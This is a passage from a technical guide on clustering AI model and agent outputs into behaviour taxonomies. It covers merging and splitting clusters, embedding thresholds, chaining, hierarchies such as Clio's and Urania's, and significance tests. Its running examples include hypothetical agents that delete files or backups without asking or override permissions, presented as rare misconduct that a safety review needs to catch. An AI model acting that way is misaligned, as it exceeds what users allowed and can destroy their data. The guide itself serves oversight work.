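4. Decide whether one written definition can cover both clusters without losing a distinction the taxonomy needs.
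5. Merge the pair under a new name and definition, or write down why the two stay apart.
6. Reassign the items, because the merge may have moved the boundaries with other clusters.
7. Check the new list for duplicates and mixed clusters, preferably with outputs that nobody has read yet.

Suppose one cluster holds steps in which an agent asks the user before deleting files, and another holds steps in which it deletes them without asking. Words such as "delete" and "directory" will probably top both clusters' term lists. The words that separate the clusters, perhaps "confirm" in one and "force" in the other, may be much further down. For this reason, Dar's tool retrieves hundreds of terms by default. He also tells the coding agent that builds the taxonomy that the top terms and a few central members are not enough evidence to accept or name a cluster.

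### Why close centroids can mislead

Centroid similarity misses duplicates when one behaviour occurs in two subject areas. The centroids of the Python and JavaScript retry clusters may be no closer than those of two unrelated clusters, in which case no sensible threshold would shortlist them. In Dar's study of four agents, the embedding clusters also depended more on what the code was about than on what the agent did.

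One remedy is to compare descriptions of the clusters instead of their centroids. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of the actions people want research agents to take, first clusters each user's preferences separately. A language model then merges clusters from different users, using only their names and descriptions. It is instructed to merge clusters that describe the same strategy even if the wording differs, and to keep subject matter out of the new names. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) instead embeds a written summary of each cluster and merges clusters whose summaries are similar enough. In one pair of clusters from the social network X, both summaries describe posts that offer a daily dose of motivation, although one also lists money, leadership and veganism. Embedding the summaries helps only if they leave out the subject, because a summary like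 "Re-runs Python tests without changing the code" will still be embedded close to other sentences about Python.

Centroid similarity also suggests false duplicates, because opposite behaviours on one subject can look almost identical. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, but negating the sentence gives a higher similarity, 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to embedding models learning from the words that surround each word. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have nearly the same context. Logs of an agent that asks before deleting a file can differ just as little from logs of one that doesn't.

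Averaging adds a further distortion. If every embedding has length 1, the similarity of two centroids is

(average similarity between the clusters) ÷ √(average similarity inside A × average similarity inside B),

where the averages inside the clusters include each item's similarity to itself. Suppose that texts from different clusters have an average similarity of 0.54. If the average inside each cluster is 0.90, the centroids have a similarity of 0.60. If the clusters are looser and the average inside each is only 0.60, the centroids have a similarity of 0.90. Broad clusters are therefore more likely to appear on a list of suspected duplicates. Two clusters that each mix asking with acting without permission could have almost the same centroid, and the right response would be to split both and regroup the parts.

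Fifty clusters form only 1,225 pairs, so a language model can compare the descriptions of every pair with little compute, and there is no need to shortlist pairs by centroid. A shortlist becomes hard to avoid at 5,000 clusters, which form about 12.5 million pairs.

### Why a threshold does not carry over to another embedding model

A cosine similarity of 0.8 means different things in different embedding models. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. People gave 24.5% of the pairs a rating of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the model that Clio uses, 17.5% of the pairs met a cosine threshold of 0.8, compared with 84.5% with gte-base. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.7 or more in the first model and about 0.2 in the second.

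The models mostly agree on which pairs are more similar, but each model's scores fall in a different range. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) describes the same difference between two small models. A score of 0.71 is a strong match in one, but a comparable match needs about 0.92 in the other, where most unrelated pairs score near 0.85.

Tacheny corrects each model's cosine scores by fitting a curve that converts them into human ratings. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people also considered similar ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% across the six models with raw scores, and from 78.9% to 85.9% with converted scores. The conversion can't change the order in which a model ranks pairs, so it doesn't help when a model ranks opposite behaviours above true duplicates.

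The conversion also depends on what the human raters meant by "similar". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual rating scale for such data is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. Someone building a taxonomy of behaviour would do better to take pairs of clusters from their own collection and rate each pair as the same behaviour or different ones. They should rate clusters rather than single texts because similarities between centroids tend to be higher than similarities between texts.

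It is also useful to check the pairs that the threshold excludes. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which combines the reasoning steps of several language-model answers, groups the steps by similarity before a language model judges which ones make the same claim. At a threshold of 0.55, the grouping excluded 83.1% of pairs from the judge's review. When the judge later reviewed those pairs, it would have merged 1.7% of them. At the same rates, a taxonomy of 50 clusters would have 1,018 excluded pairs, including about 17 duplicates. An analyst can estimate the number of missed duplicates by judging a random sample of the excluded pairs, although the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the judge.

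### How chains of similar clusters form

Suppose that in cluster A an agent asks before deleting a file, in cluster B it announces the deletion and goes ahead, and in cluster C it deletes the file without mentioning it. A and B have a similarity of 0.92, B and C have 0.91, and A and C have 0.78. With a threshold of 0.90, the result depends on the merge rule.

| Merge rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Join all clusters connected by links of at least 0.90 | {A, B, C} |
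| Require every pair in a group to reach 0.90 | {A, B} {C} |
| Merge A and B, then compare their new centroid with C; A and B the same size | {A, B} {C} |
| Merge A and B, then compare their new centroid with C; B nine times as large as A | {A, B, C} |

The rule in the top row puts asking permission and deleting silently in one cluster, although their similarity to each other is far below the threshold. This is called chaining, and longer chains can join clusters that have nothing in common. In a chain of five clusters, each with a similarity of 0.90 to the next, the two at the ends can have a similarity as low as −0.23.

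Requiring every pair to pass prevents this, but the result can depend on tiny differences. B joins A because 0.92 is slightly more than 0.91, and a new sample of outputs could easily reverse the order and put B with C. Someone who cares whether the user had a chance to object would merge B and C on principle, since only asking gives the user that chance.

The last two rows of the table compare the same three behaviours at different frequencies, and show why cluster size matters when the software replaces two centroids with their weighted average. If A and B are the same size and their centroids have length 1, the new centroid has a similarity of 0.86 to C and the merging stops. If B is nine times as large, the new centroid stays close to B and its similarity to C is just over 0.90, so C joins in the next round.

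*TopicMerge* (2026) limits chaining within each round. It starts from deliberately fine clusters, has a language model judge candidate pairs, and ranks the approved merges. It then carries out only merges that don't share a cluster, so it can't merge A with B and B with C in the same round. The language model writes a new label for each merged cluster, and the process repeats until no merges remain. Chains can still build up over several rounds, especially if the labels grow broader. For example, silent deletion doesn't fit a cluster labelled "Asks before deleting files", but it would fit if a merge changed the label to "Handles file deletion". Checking each proposed merge against the original definitions as well as the latest one would help to catch this.

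Merging all connected items is more defensible when they are variant spellings of a name. "Math reasoning", "maths reasoning" and "mathematical reasoning" belong together even if the similarity between the two least similar forms is below the threshold. Merging this way is riskier for clusters of behaviour, because a series of small differences can connect acceptable conduct to misconduct.

### Reassigning items after a merge

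Even a correct merge can put items in the wrong cluster if the algorithm then reassigns each item to the nearest centroid. Suppose the Python retries centre on 0 along some line and the JavaScript retries on 10, with a hundred steps in each cluster, and a third cluster, of ordinary edits to JavaScript settings, centres on 8. Merging the two retry clusters puts their combined centroid at 5. The JavaScript retries at 10 are now 5 away from their own centroid but only 2 away from the settings centroid, so the algorithm will move them to the settings cluster, and the taxonomy's entry for blind retrying will lose half its cases.

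Dar's tool averages centroids in this way, weighted by size. This rarely causes trouble for clusters that were already close together, but duplicates from distant subject areas need different treatment. The analyst can keep both old centroids and give them the same name, keep both clusters as branches of one entry, or assign items by a written definition, which Dar's tool also allows.

### How RepBench arrived at 182 clusters

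In *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) use several of these steps on a large scale to list the abilities and tendencies that AI benchmarks are said to measure, such as causal reasoning or resistance to sycophancy. They extracted 14,896 mentions of these from 13,427 benchmark papers, standardised the names, embedded each name with its definition, and linked close neighbours with a similarity of 0.90 or more. Each connected group of names became one concept, which left 9,576 concepts. Because this step uses the connected-links rule, it can chain, though mostly among near-identical names.

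They then ran k-means with k = 200. A language model named and defined each cluster, flagged concepts that didn't belong, and considered merging pairs of clusters whose centroids had a similarity of at least 0.80. A final audit checked that every cluster described something a model could have or do, rather than a by-product of how people run evaluations. Independent votes settled reviewers' disagreements about excluding a cluster. The result was 182 clusters.

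The software merges names automatically at 0.90, so that threshold needs to be strict. The 0.80 threshold can be looser because a language model still decides whether to merge. The looser threshold adds only some extra reading and misses fewer duplicates.

However, the final count depends heavily on the starting number. The later steps merge and remove clusters but don't divide them, so the total could only fall from 200, and it fell by 18. A cluster that held two abilities after k-means would keep both unless the language model flagged one as outlying. If Li and colleagues had started with 400 clusters, the same audit might well have ended with more than 200.

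Some of the surviving names are also similar. The list includes both "temporal reasoning" and "temporal reasoning and forecasting", and both "factual consistency and hallucination detection" and "factual grounding and hallucination resistance". The second pair is easier to defend, because a model may be good at spotting invented facts in someone else's text and still invent its own. "Cross lingual knowledge grounding" and "cultural grounding and adaptation" have the same example question, about a Vietnamese family's favourite dish to eat with rice. These two clusters may still be distinct, since one question can measure two abilities, but a reader would need their definitions to tell them apart.

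### Finding and splitting mixed clusters

Reading for duplicates often turns up mixed clusters, which an analyst should split before deciding on merges. Dar tells the coding agent to suspect a mixed cluster when members at the edge describe a different activity from those at the centre, when members lie unusually far apart, or when the cluster holds a large share of all steps and so has probably absorbed several behaviours. The agent has to check the text to confirm that a cluster is mixed before splitting it. It can then run k-means inside the cluster, write search patterns for the parts, or define them in words.

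An analyst who looked only at distances would not notice that the cluster of permission errors is mixed, because its members lie close together. Running k-means inside it might divide the steps by file type rather than by whether the model asked the user or changed the permissions, so the analyst has to write definitions of those two behaviours and sort the steps by them.

Automatic rules for splitting have a similar weakness. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that clusters complaints to a cloud-computing provider and adds new ones daily. If the clusters in a service area, such as storage or billing, score poorly for separation, the system splits any cluster whose members' average distance from their centroid is at least two standard deviations above that cluster's own past average.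 The rule can detect a cluster that has become broader, but it will miss one that was mixed from the start, because that cluster's past average is also high.

The system merges clusters more cautiously. When two centroids have a similarity above 0.92, a language model reads the clusters' names, summaries and sample complaints, decides whether to merge them, and gives a reason. But the system only compares clusters within the same service area. If customers report one login fault under both networking and identity, the system never considers merging the two clusters.

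Dar also describes an experimental method that starts without a target number of categories. It uses a decision model, which picks from a list of answers and gives probabilities but writes no text. The steps arrive in batches, in a fixed random order, and the model assigns each to an existing category or to "new behavior". After each batch, it answers four kinds of question:

(a) whether a category's description fits its members;

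(b) whether a category holds more than one behaviour;

(c) whether the members of two categories fit both equally well;

(d) whether the steps without a category share a behaviour that the list lacks.

The method makes only the few edits with the strongest support, and a language model writes the new or revised categories. The method keeps a split only if the decision model can tell the parts apart. This is also a good test for human analysts, who can shuffle the members of two clusters and have someone sort them again using the written definitions. If that person can't, the clusters need better definitions or should be merged. The method stops when the number of categories has held steady for a few batches and the latest batch has added none. It then uses the finished list to reassign every step it has read.

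The number of categories still depends on the lower and upper limits the user sets on each category's share of the steps. The method drops categories below the lower limit, prioritises splitting those above the upper limit, and blocks any merge that would create a category above the upper limit. With a lower limit of 2%, for example, a flat list can have at most 50 categories. The order of the steps may also matter because early categories influence where later steps go, so an analyst should repeat the construction with the steps in other orders. Dar hasn't yet tested using decision models throughout the full system.

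### Merging and auditing with several agents

The method that Löwe and Silcock compared with human labels on seven collections checks its draft taxonomy on texts that played no part in creating it. A coordinating language model decides which of five kinds of agent to call next:

- Six or seven proposers each read a random sample of texts and draft a list of clusters, noting which texts support each one. Their instructions differ on purpose, so that some look for fine distinctions and others merge when in doubt.
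- A synthesizer combines the drafts. It looks for clusters with similar names and descriptions, and reads a few supporting texts from each before merging them. It keeps clusters that appear in only one draft but marks them as less certain.
- An auditor takes texts that no agent has read and assigns each one to a cluster or to none, with a confidence from 1 to 5. It flags clusters whose average confidence is below 3.
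- A critic looks for overlapping clusters, gaps, uneven levels of detail and unclear boundaries.
- An investigator searches the collection for evidence on one specific doubt, such as whether two clusters should merge. It can recommend merging, splitting, renaming, adding or removing clusters, or leaving them alone.

After any structural change, the auditor retests the taxonomy on fresh texts. The process normally ends when the critic has no serious objection, more than 85% of audited texts fit some cluster, and every cluster has an average confidence of at least 4. A cheaper model then sorts the whole collection using only the written definitions, so membership in a merged cluster doesn't depend on its centroid.

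The audits found clusters that looked like duplicates but weren't. In the voice-assistant requests, the auditor assigned only two of five likely texts to a cluster about current traffic, so the investigator considered merging it with a cluster about directions. A search found at least 16 requests about traffic itself. The investigator concluded that the definitions were unclear and had both rewritten instead of merging the clusters, and 14 of the 15 traffic requests later reached the right cluster. A bank-query cluster called "Wrong cashback amount received" had an average confidence of 2.4 because the synthesizer had misread its evidence, which was about customers receiving the wrong amount of cash from a machine. Correcting the definition raised the confidence above 4.

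The investigator reached a worse decision on the Stack Exchange titles. The synthesizer had correctly separated three blockchain platforms, but the two smaller ones had only 19 and 15 titles in the whole collection, and the audits kept finding only one to four titles for each. The investigator merged all three on the grounds that they served the same kind of developer. Löwe and Silcock conclude that the process treated a shortage of recognisable titles as evidence that the clusters weren't real.

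A split can also fail. In the 20 Newsgroups collection, the investigator divided a vague cluster on American politics into three. At the next audit, the auditor couldn't distinguish the foreign policy part from the law part, and a second investigation merged those two back together. The third part, on gender and reproductive rights, remained a separate cluster.

Löwe and Silcock also tested how much the review by the auditor, critic and investigator adds. When they skipped it and sorted the texts with the synthesizer's first taxonomy, the average ARI against the human labels fell by only 0.01. In this tuned version, most of the agreement with the human labels evidently came from the proposers and the synthesizer.

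The review changed much more when the first draft was poor. The table shows the total difference, across the seven collections, between the number of clusters and the human number before and after the review.

| Texts read by each proposer | Error in first draft | Error after review | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual number | 57 | 19 | 38 |
| Usual number | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| Twice the usual number | 47 | 25 | 22 |

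With half the usual texts, the review cut the error in the number of clusters from 57 to 19, and the coordinator called for about a third more investigations. This supports the claim that the review does more when there is more to fix. But each row comes from one run per collection, and proposers that read twice as many texts produced a worse first draft, which suggests a good deal of chance variation. All these runs also had a target range based on the human count, and the critic checks that the number of clusters lies inside it, so part of the correction may come from the range. Better agreement on which texts belong together would be stronger evidence than a closer count, but Löwe and Silcock don't report ARI for the runs with altered samples.

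An analyst who works by hand can benefit from setting aside a few hundred outputs before clustering. This takes almost no effort, and it lets the analyst test the final definitions on outputs they didn't read while writing them.

### Rare behaviours and the merge log

A wrong merge usually does more harm than a missed one. A missed merge makes an engineer read about the same behaviour twice, but a wrong merge can remove a rare, dangerous behaviour from the list by combining it with a common, harmless one.

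Suppose an agent asks before deleting files in 9,000 steps and deletes a backup without asking in 40, and the two behaviours form separate clusters. Their centroids are close, so someone merges them under the name "Handles file deletion". The 40 steps now make up 0.44% of the merged cluster and barely move its centroid. A reviewer who reads 50 members at random has about an 80% chance of seeing none of them. Reading members at the edge may not help either, if the logs differ by only a word or two.

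Rules that favour short lists increase this risk. *DRACULA* uses a prompt that favours one merged cluster over many tiny ones, which makes sense for an overview of what users commonly want. The lower limit in Dar's experimental method removes small categories, however serious they are. In a safety review, the analyst should look at what a small cluster contains before considering its size, and keep it separate if a reviewer would respond to it differently.

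Some bad merges will still happen, so the analyst should keep a log that makes them reversible. For each pair considered, the log should record the old clusters and their sizes, their similarity and the embedding model used to measure it, the texts someone read, the decision and the reason. It should also record each item's original cluster. Without that record, undoing the merge of 9,040 steps would require sorting them all again.

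Existing systems keep parts of such a log. The *DRACULA* prompt requires every original cluster to appear in exactly one merged cluster, so a simple script can detect any that the language model dropped. Löwe and Silcock's investigator records its searches, the texts it read and its reasoning. It also records the changes it rejected, so that other agents don't reconsider them. Dar's tool keeps every published version of a taxonomy readable. Pattnayak and colleagues archive outdated clusters instead of deleting them. Li and colleagues publish a log of 64 doubtful matches between datasets and the abilities they are supposed to measure, including the 25 they removed. But that log covers only the datasets. To trace how 200 clusters became 182, a reader would need a similar record of the merges and exclusions.

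## Building a hierarchy and deciding where to stop splitting

If an analyst can't decide whether a coding agent's Python retries and JavaScript retries are one behaviour or two, they can keep both clusters as branches of one entry, "Repeats a failed command unchanged". Doing this throughout the taxonomy turns a flat list into a tree. A manager can then read a dozen broad categories, and an engineer can open one to see the narrower ones inside it.

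A tree has a different number of clusters at each level, so any chart or comparison still requires choosing a level. In a sample of one million Claude.ai conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that the largest of Clio's top-level categories was web and mobile application development, with just over 10% of conversations. They put coding as a whole at 15–25% across their own data and two public collections. A tree with one top-level category for all coding would therefore give readers a different impression of how much coding dominates the same conversations.

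### Dendrograms and where to cut them

Agglomerative clustering produces a tree if it merges clusters until all the items are in one. A dendrogram draws those merges, with the items along the bottom and a bar for each merge at a height equal to the distance between the two clusters. For example, eight items could be at 0, 1, 3, 4, 10, 11, 13 and 14, with the distance between two clusters defined as the gap between their nearest members. Four bars at height 1 join the items into pairs, two at height 2 join the pairs into halves, and one at height 6 joins the halves.

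A horizontal line across the dendrogram cuts it into clusters. A line at 1.5 gives four clusters, and a line at 4 gives two. No single line gives three, but an analyst can get three by stopping at a different height in each branch, for example by keeping the left half whole and dividing the right half into pairs. Allowing different heights gives 26 ways to divide the items in this small tree, compared with four for a single line.

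Taxonomies of behaviour often need to stop splitting at different depths in different branches. An agent might have one standard way of refusing a request and a dozen ways of mishandling files, so a single cut across the hierarchy that separates the dozen could also divide the refusals by their wording. The drawback of varying the depth is that the analyst has to justify a stopping point for every branch.

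Agglomerative clustering produces a tree for any data, even evenly scattered points with no groups. Its clusters nest because the algorithm only merges them, so the nesting is not evidence that the behaviours form a hierarchy.

### Merging from the bottom and splitting from the top

Agglomerative clustering makes its small merges first and can't undo them. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) notes that this makes the result highly sensitive to small changes in the data. The alternative is to start with all the items in one cluster and split repeatedly, for instance by running k-means with k = 2 inside each cluster, but this method makes its large splits first and can't undo them either.

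Six items at 0, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 11 show the difference. Most people would see a tight group of four with one stray item on either side. Agglomerative clustering by average distance forms that group before it adds the strays. K-means with k = 2 returns {0, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 11}, because their total squared error is 28, compared with 29.2 for separating a single stray from the rest. This first split divides the group of four, and no later split can reunite 5 and 6.

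Both methods also depend on which behaviours the embeddings place close together. If the embeddings mainly reflect subject matter, the top of the tree will separate databases from web pages, while asking the user and overriding a permission may join near the bottom. A safety reviewer would probably want the main branches to separate asking from overriding, with the subjects below them.

### How Clio builds its hierarchy

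A language model can build the upper levels from the names of clusters instead of from distances between items. Clio does this after k-means has formed the base clusters, and repeats the following steps for each new level:

1. Embed each cluster's name and description.
2. Run k-means on these embeddings to form neighbourhoods that average 40 clusters, because the full list may be too long for Claude to read at once.
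3. Have Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, so that themes on a boundary are less likely to be counted twice or missed.
4. Have Claude combine the proposals from all the neighbourhoods and remove duplicates.
5. Have Claude assign each lower-level cluster to the best category on the list, in a freshly shuffled order so that position doesn't influence the choice.
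6. Have Claude write a new name and description for each category from the clusters it received.

The analyst sets the number of top categories and the number of levels, and a formula sets targets for the levels in between so that the count shrinks by the same ratio at each step. With 1,000 base clusters, 40 top categories and three levels, the middle level has a target of 200. With four levels, the two middle levels have targets of about 342 and 117. The prompts let Claude return between half and one and a half times the target. The middle counts, like the top one, therefore follow from choices about how to browse the data and are not discoveries about its structure.

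The prompts also tell Claude to prefer specific names to vague ones, and to slightly prefer categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour. The second preference is sensible for a system meant to detect abuse, but it makes a harmful theme more likely to get its own branch than a harmless theme of the same size. Counting branches is therefore a poor way to compare how varied harmful and harmless uses are.

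Step 6 keeps names accurate when the assignments differ from the proposals. However, it also means Claude sorted the clusters by one set of names and the reader sees another. If a category gained a few unexpected clusters, its new name may be broader than the old one, and Claude might have assigned it still more clusters under the new name. An analyst could repeat the assignment with the new names and count how many clusters move.

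Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and agglomerative methods for this stage but got worse results. They tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats, generated by choosing broad categories, then narrower ones, then writing conversations. Clio's clusters recovered the correct broad category for 94% of the chats, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that Clio can recover a hierarchy when the data were generated from one, but real conversations may not follow a hierarchy, and the test doesn't show whether they do.

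### Urania's two levels

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that summarises chatbot conversations under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any single conversation. Its hierarchy follows Clio's approach but has only two levels. The system produces about 4,000 low-level summaries and runs k-means on their embeddings with k at about 70. Gemini names the resulting groups and removes overlaps between the names. The system then embeds the names, assigns each low-level cluster to the nearest name, and renames each group to match its new contents.

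Urania differs from Clio mainly in how it assigns clusters to groups. It uses embedding distance, while Clio uses a language model's judgment. Using distance takes less compute, but some of the assignments are poor. A cluster about handling data in Python and a cluster about an assistant introducing itself both end up under "Diverse AI Applications, Analysis, and Performance". A profile of a chemical company goes under "Broad AI Applications, Ethics, and General Knowledge". Clusters that fit nowhere else may end up under vague names like these because the embedding of a vague name is moderately close to almost everything. Renaming a group after it has received such a mixture can make its name even vaguer.

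The privacy protection probably contributes too. Urania generates each low-level summary from a few keywords on a preset list, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge loses detail. In one example, a greeting in Portuguese is in a low-level cluster about an AI travel assistant, an error that choosing a different parent cluster can't correct.

### Comparing runs at different resolutions

Analysts sometimes run k-means separately with k = 10, 50 and 200 and present the results as three levels of a taxonomy, but the smaller clusters may not fit inside the larger ones. For the six items above, k = 2 gives {0, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 11}, but k = 3 gives {0}, {4, 5, 6, 7} and {11}. Half of the middle cluster comes from each k = 2 cluster, so it has no single parent.

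*Clustering trees* (Zappia and Oshlack, 2018) presents a diagram that shows such movements and a software package, clustree, that draws it. Each row shows the clusters at one resolution, with the coarsest at the top. Lines connect clusters in neighbouring rows that share items. A line's in-proportion is the number of shared items divided by the size of the finer cluster. In the example, the line from {0, 4, 5} to {0} has an in-proportion of 1, and the two lines into {4, 5, 6, 7} each have 0.5. The software can hide lines with a low in-proportion to keep the diagram readable, but hiding too many also hides the evidence that the levels don't nest.

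Zappia and Oshlack tested the diagram on simulated data with a known number of groups, using k-means with k from 1 to 8. When the data were pure noise or a single group, new clusters contained items from several parents, and many items switched branches from row to row. With more real groups, the diagram had clear branches, and items switched mostly in certain parts of it.

They also used a classic set of measurements from 150 irises of three species. One branch stays the same at every k, and the other splits cleanly in two at k = 3. At k = 4 and k = 5, new clusters take flowers from more than one branch, which suggests that the algorithm is dividing the species arbitrarily.

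The diagram doesn't select a resolution. In a collection of 2,700 immune cells, the clusters barely change over two ranges of the resolution setting, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.7 to 1.0. There is a good biological reason to use the finer range, because it separates two kinds of T cell that biologists already recognise. The diagram can also help explain why a cluster failed a resampling test. *Molecular and spatial transcriptomic classification of midbrain dopamine neurons* uses it at a series of resolutions to look for causes of low stability, such as two clusters merging or a small one being divided between its neighbours.

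### HDBSCAN's tree and its stability score

HDBSCAN also builds a tree, then chooses clusters from it without cutting at a single height. It first simplifies the tree by recording a split only where both parts reach the minimum cluster size (McInnes and Healy, 2017, *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*). With a minimum of three, neither half of the eight items can split into pairs, so the result is two clusters. With a minimum of two, both levels remain in the tree, and HDBSCAN uses the score to choose between them.

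The stability score of a cluster C is

S(C) = sum over the items in C of (1 / limit at which the item leaves C − 1 / limit at which C appears).

"Stability" here means that a cluster persists over a range of distance limits, not that it reappears in a new sample. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) describes how HDBSCAN uses stability to select clusters. HDBSCAN works up from the bottom of the tree, comparing each cluster's stability score with the total for the best clusters below it. It keeps whichever option scores higher and uses that score in the comparison at the next level up.

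This score favours the four pairs when HDBSCAN uses the plain distances, although the two halves last over a wider range of the distance limit. The conflict comes from the scale we use to measure how long a cluster lasts.

| Scale | One half | Its two pairs together | Preferred count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit | 4 × (6 − 2) = 16 | 4 × (2 − 1) = 4 | 2 |
| Logarithm of the limit | 4 × ln(6/2) = 4.39 | 4 × ln(2/1) = 2.77 | 2 |
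| 1 / limit (HDBSCAN) | 4 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 1.33 | 4 × (1/1 − 1/2) = 2 | 4 |

Moving the halves further apart doesn't change which clusters HDBSCAN selects. As the gap between them grows, the score of each half approaches 4 × 1/2 = 2 but never exceeds the score of its pairs.

McInnes and Healy use 1 divided by distance because it approximates how crowded a region is. The algorithm can then find a compact cluster in a crowded region and a loose one in a sparse region, which a single distance threshold often can't do. Both rules are reasonable ways to favour clusters that last, so their different results for the eight items are a reason to report both levels.

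HDBSCAN's scale gives great weight to near-copies in text. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 agent steps appears at a distance limit of 0.5. At 0.4, forty near-copies of one failed request separate from the rest and stay together down to 0.01. The whole cluster scores 1,000 × (2.5 − 2) = 500, and the forty copies score 40 × (100 − 2.5) = 3,900. HDBSCAN will therefore split the cluster, even if this does not improve the grouping of the other 960 steps. Removing repeats before clustering, or measuring crowding by a more distant neighbour, reduces the problem.

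Analysts can also set HDBSCAN to select the smallest clusters, at the ends of the tree, regardless of the score. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), a paper on finding groups of young stars, warns that only the minimum cluster size then limits the splitting, so the clusters can reflect random variation in density.

### Testing whether a split is more than chance

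Instead of scoring whole levels, an analyst can consider one split at a time and stop when the evidence runs out. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, developed a test for this. At each point where the tree divides, the test checks whether a single bell-shaped cloud could have produced a division as strong:

1. Take only the items below that point and fit one bell-shaped cloud to them.
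2. Draw 1,000 artificial sets of the same size from the cloud.
3. Cluster each artificial set with the algorithm that built the tree, and measure how strongly its top two clusters separate.
4. Calculate the share of artificial sets that separate at least as strongly as the real items. This is the p-value.

The test avoids the false positives that come from clustering and testing the same data, because the artificial sets go through the clustering too. It starts at the top of the tree and only tests a branch if the split above it passed. To limit the overall risk of a false split, it also uses a stricter cutoff for smaller branches:

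cutoff = α × (items in the branch − 1) / (items in the whole tree − 1),

where α is the accepted risk of any false split, usually 0.05. In one of Kimes and colleagues' examples, a branch holds 96 of 150 items, so the cutoff is 0.032. The split has a p-value of 0.020 by one measure of separation and 0 by another, so it passes on both.

This correction makes rare behaviours hard to separate. In a collection of 10,000 steps, a branch of 101 steps has to reach a p-value of 0.0005. A thousand artificial sets are too few to estimate such a small p-value precisely, so Kimes and colleagues also estimate it from a smooth curve fitted to the simulated results. *U-statistical inference for hierarchical clustering* (2018) applies the same kind of correction to repeated splitting, and stops when a group is judged homogeneous or has three or fewer members.

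Wu and colleagues instead add a little randomness to the merging. Their algorithm usually merges the closest clusters but sometimes chooses a more distant pair, with a probability that falls steeply as the distance grows. For example, once the eight items have formed four pairs, the algorithm would merge pairs from opposite halves only about 0.3% of the time at the low level of randomness they suggest, if we use average distances. Because the probability of every possible merge is known, the test can correct exactly for how the algorithm selected the clusters, without simulations. Wu and colleagues combine the tests into an estimate of the number of clusters. Their method limits the probability that this estimate is too high, but not the probability that it is too low.

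That guarantee depends on assumptions like those of the test by Gao and colleagues, and these assumptions suit embeddings poorly. The test by Kimes and colleagues allows the cloud of items to be longer in some directions than in others, which is more realistic. Even so, a rejection only means that the items don't form one bell-shaped cloud, and there may still be no gap between the two parts.

Biologists have studied excessive splitting closely because they routinely define cell types by clustering cells by gene activity. Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, extended the test by Kimes and colleagues to this kind of data. They applied it to large atlases of human lung and mouse cerebellum cells and found several cases where the clusters were finer than the evidence supported. Their method also recovered cell types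 that laboratory experiments had confirmed. It can account for differences between batches of measurements that are unrelated to cell type. Model outputs have similar batches, such as the steps of one agent run or the replies to one prompt.

Splitting too far also causes errors in later analysis. DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues warn in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* that comparing the genes of over-split clusters produces false discoveries. Comparing the vocabulary of two halves of one behaviour carries the same risk.

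An analyst can keep a doubtful split by placing it at a lower level of the tree. *MultiK*, a tool for choosing the number of cell types, tests every pair of clusters and places the results on a dendrogram of the cluster averages. It calls a cluster a class if every split separating it from the others is significant, and a subclass otherwise. A taxonomy of behaviour could similarly use the well-supported clusters as main entries and list the others beneath them.

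### Minimum support and distinguishable children

A significance test is run on the embeddings, so it can accept a split that doesn't separate different behaviours and reject one that does. Splitting the blind retries by programming language would probably pass easily, since the words differ so much. Splitting 200 permission errors into 150 where the agent asks and 50 where it overrides the permission matters far more to a safety reviewer, but it might fail because the logs are nearly the same.

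Two simpler rules help here. The first is minimum support, which requires each child cluster to have enough items from enough independent sources. Twenty steps from a single run are weak evidence for a cluster, so the rule should set a minimum number of runs as well as steps. An analyst can exempt serious misconduct and list it with a note that the evidence is limited.

The other rule is to check splits with the same sorting test used for merges. If readers can't sort the items into the right children using only the written definitions, the split isn't worth keeping, however small its p-value. If they can, and they would respond differently to the two children, the split is worth keeping even when the embeddings show no gap. But someone has to think of the distinction before readers can test it, and clustering won't find one that the embeddings barely capture.

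### Choosing a level with pairwise questions

A user who can't name the right number of clusters can often say whether two texts belong together. *ClusterLLM* (Zhang, Wang and Shang, 2023) uses such pairwise judgements to choose a level in a merge tree. It sets the grouping criterion separately, by asking a language model questions of the form "is A closer to B or to C?" and using the answers to adjust the embedding model. These questions don't address how fine the clusters should be.

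To choose the number of clusters, the method builds a merge tree and considers every level from 200 clusters down to 2. At each merge, it draws one or three pairs of texts, with one text from each of the two clusters about to join, and asks the language model whether the texts in each pair belong to the same category. That takes 198 or 594 questions in total. The prompt includes four example pairs, two marked as the same and two as different, to show the level of detail the user wants. The method then selects the level whose clusters agree best with the answers.

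Zhang and colleagues tested this on three collections of requests to assistants, each labelled by people for both narrow intent and broad domain. The last column shows the method's results when the questions are answered from the human labels, so every answer is correct.

| Collection and labels | Human categories | Silhouette | BIC | GPT-3.5, three pairs per merge | GPT-4, one pair per merge | Human labels, three pairs per merge |
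|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTOP, intents | 102 | 11 | 69 | 92 | 53 | 37 |
| MTOP, domains | 11 | 11 | 64 | 18 | 8 | 11 |
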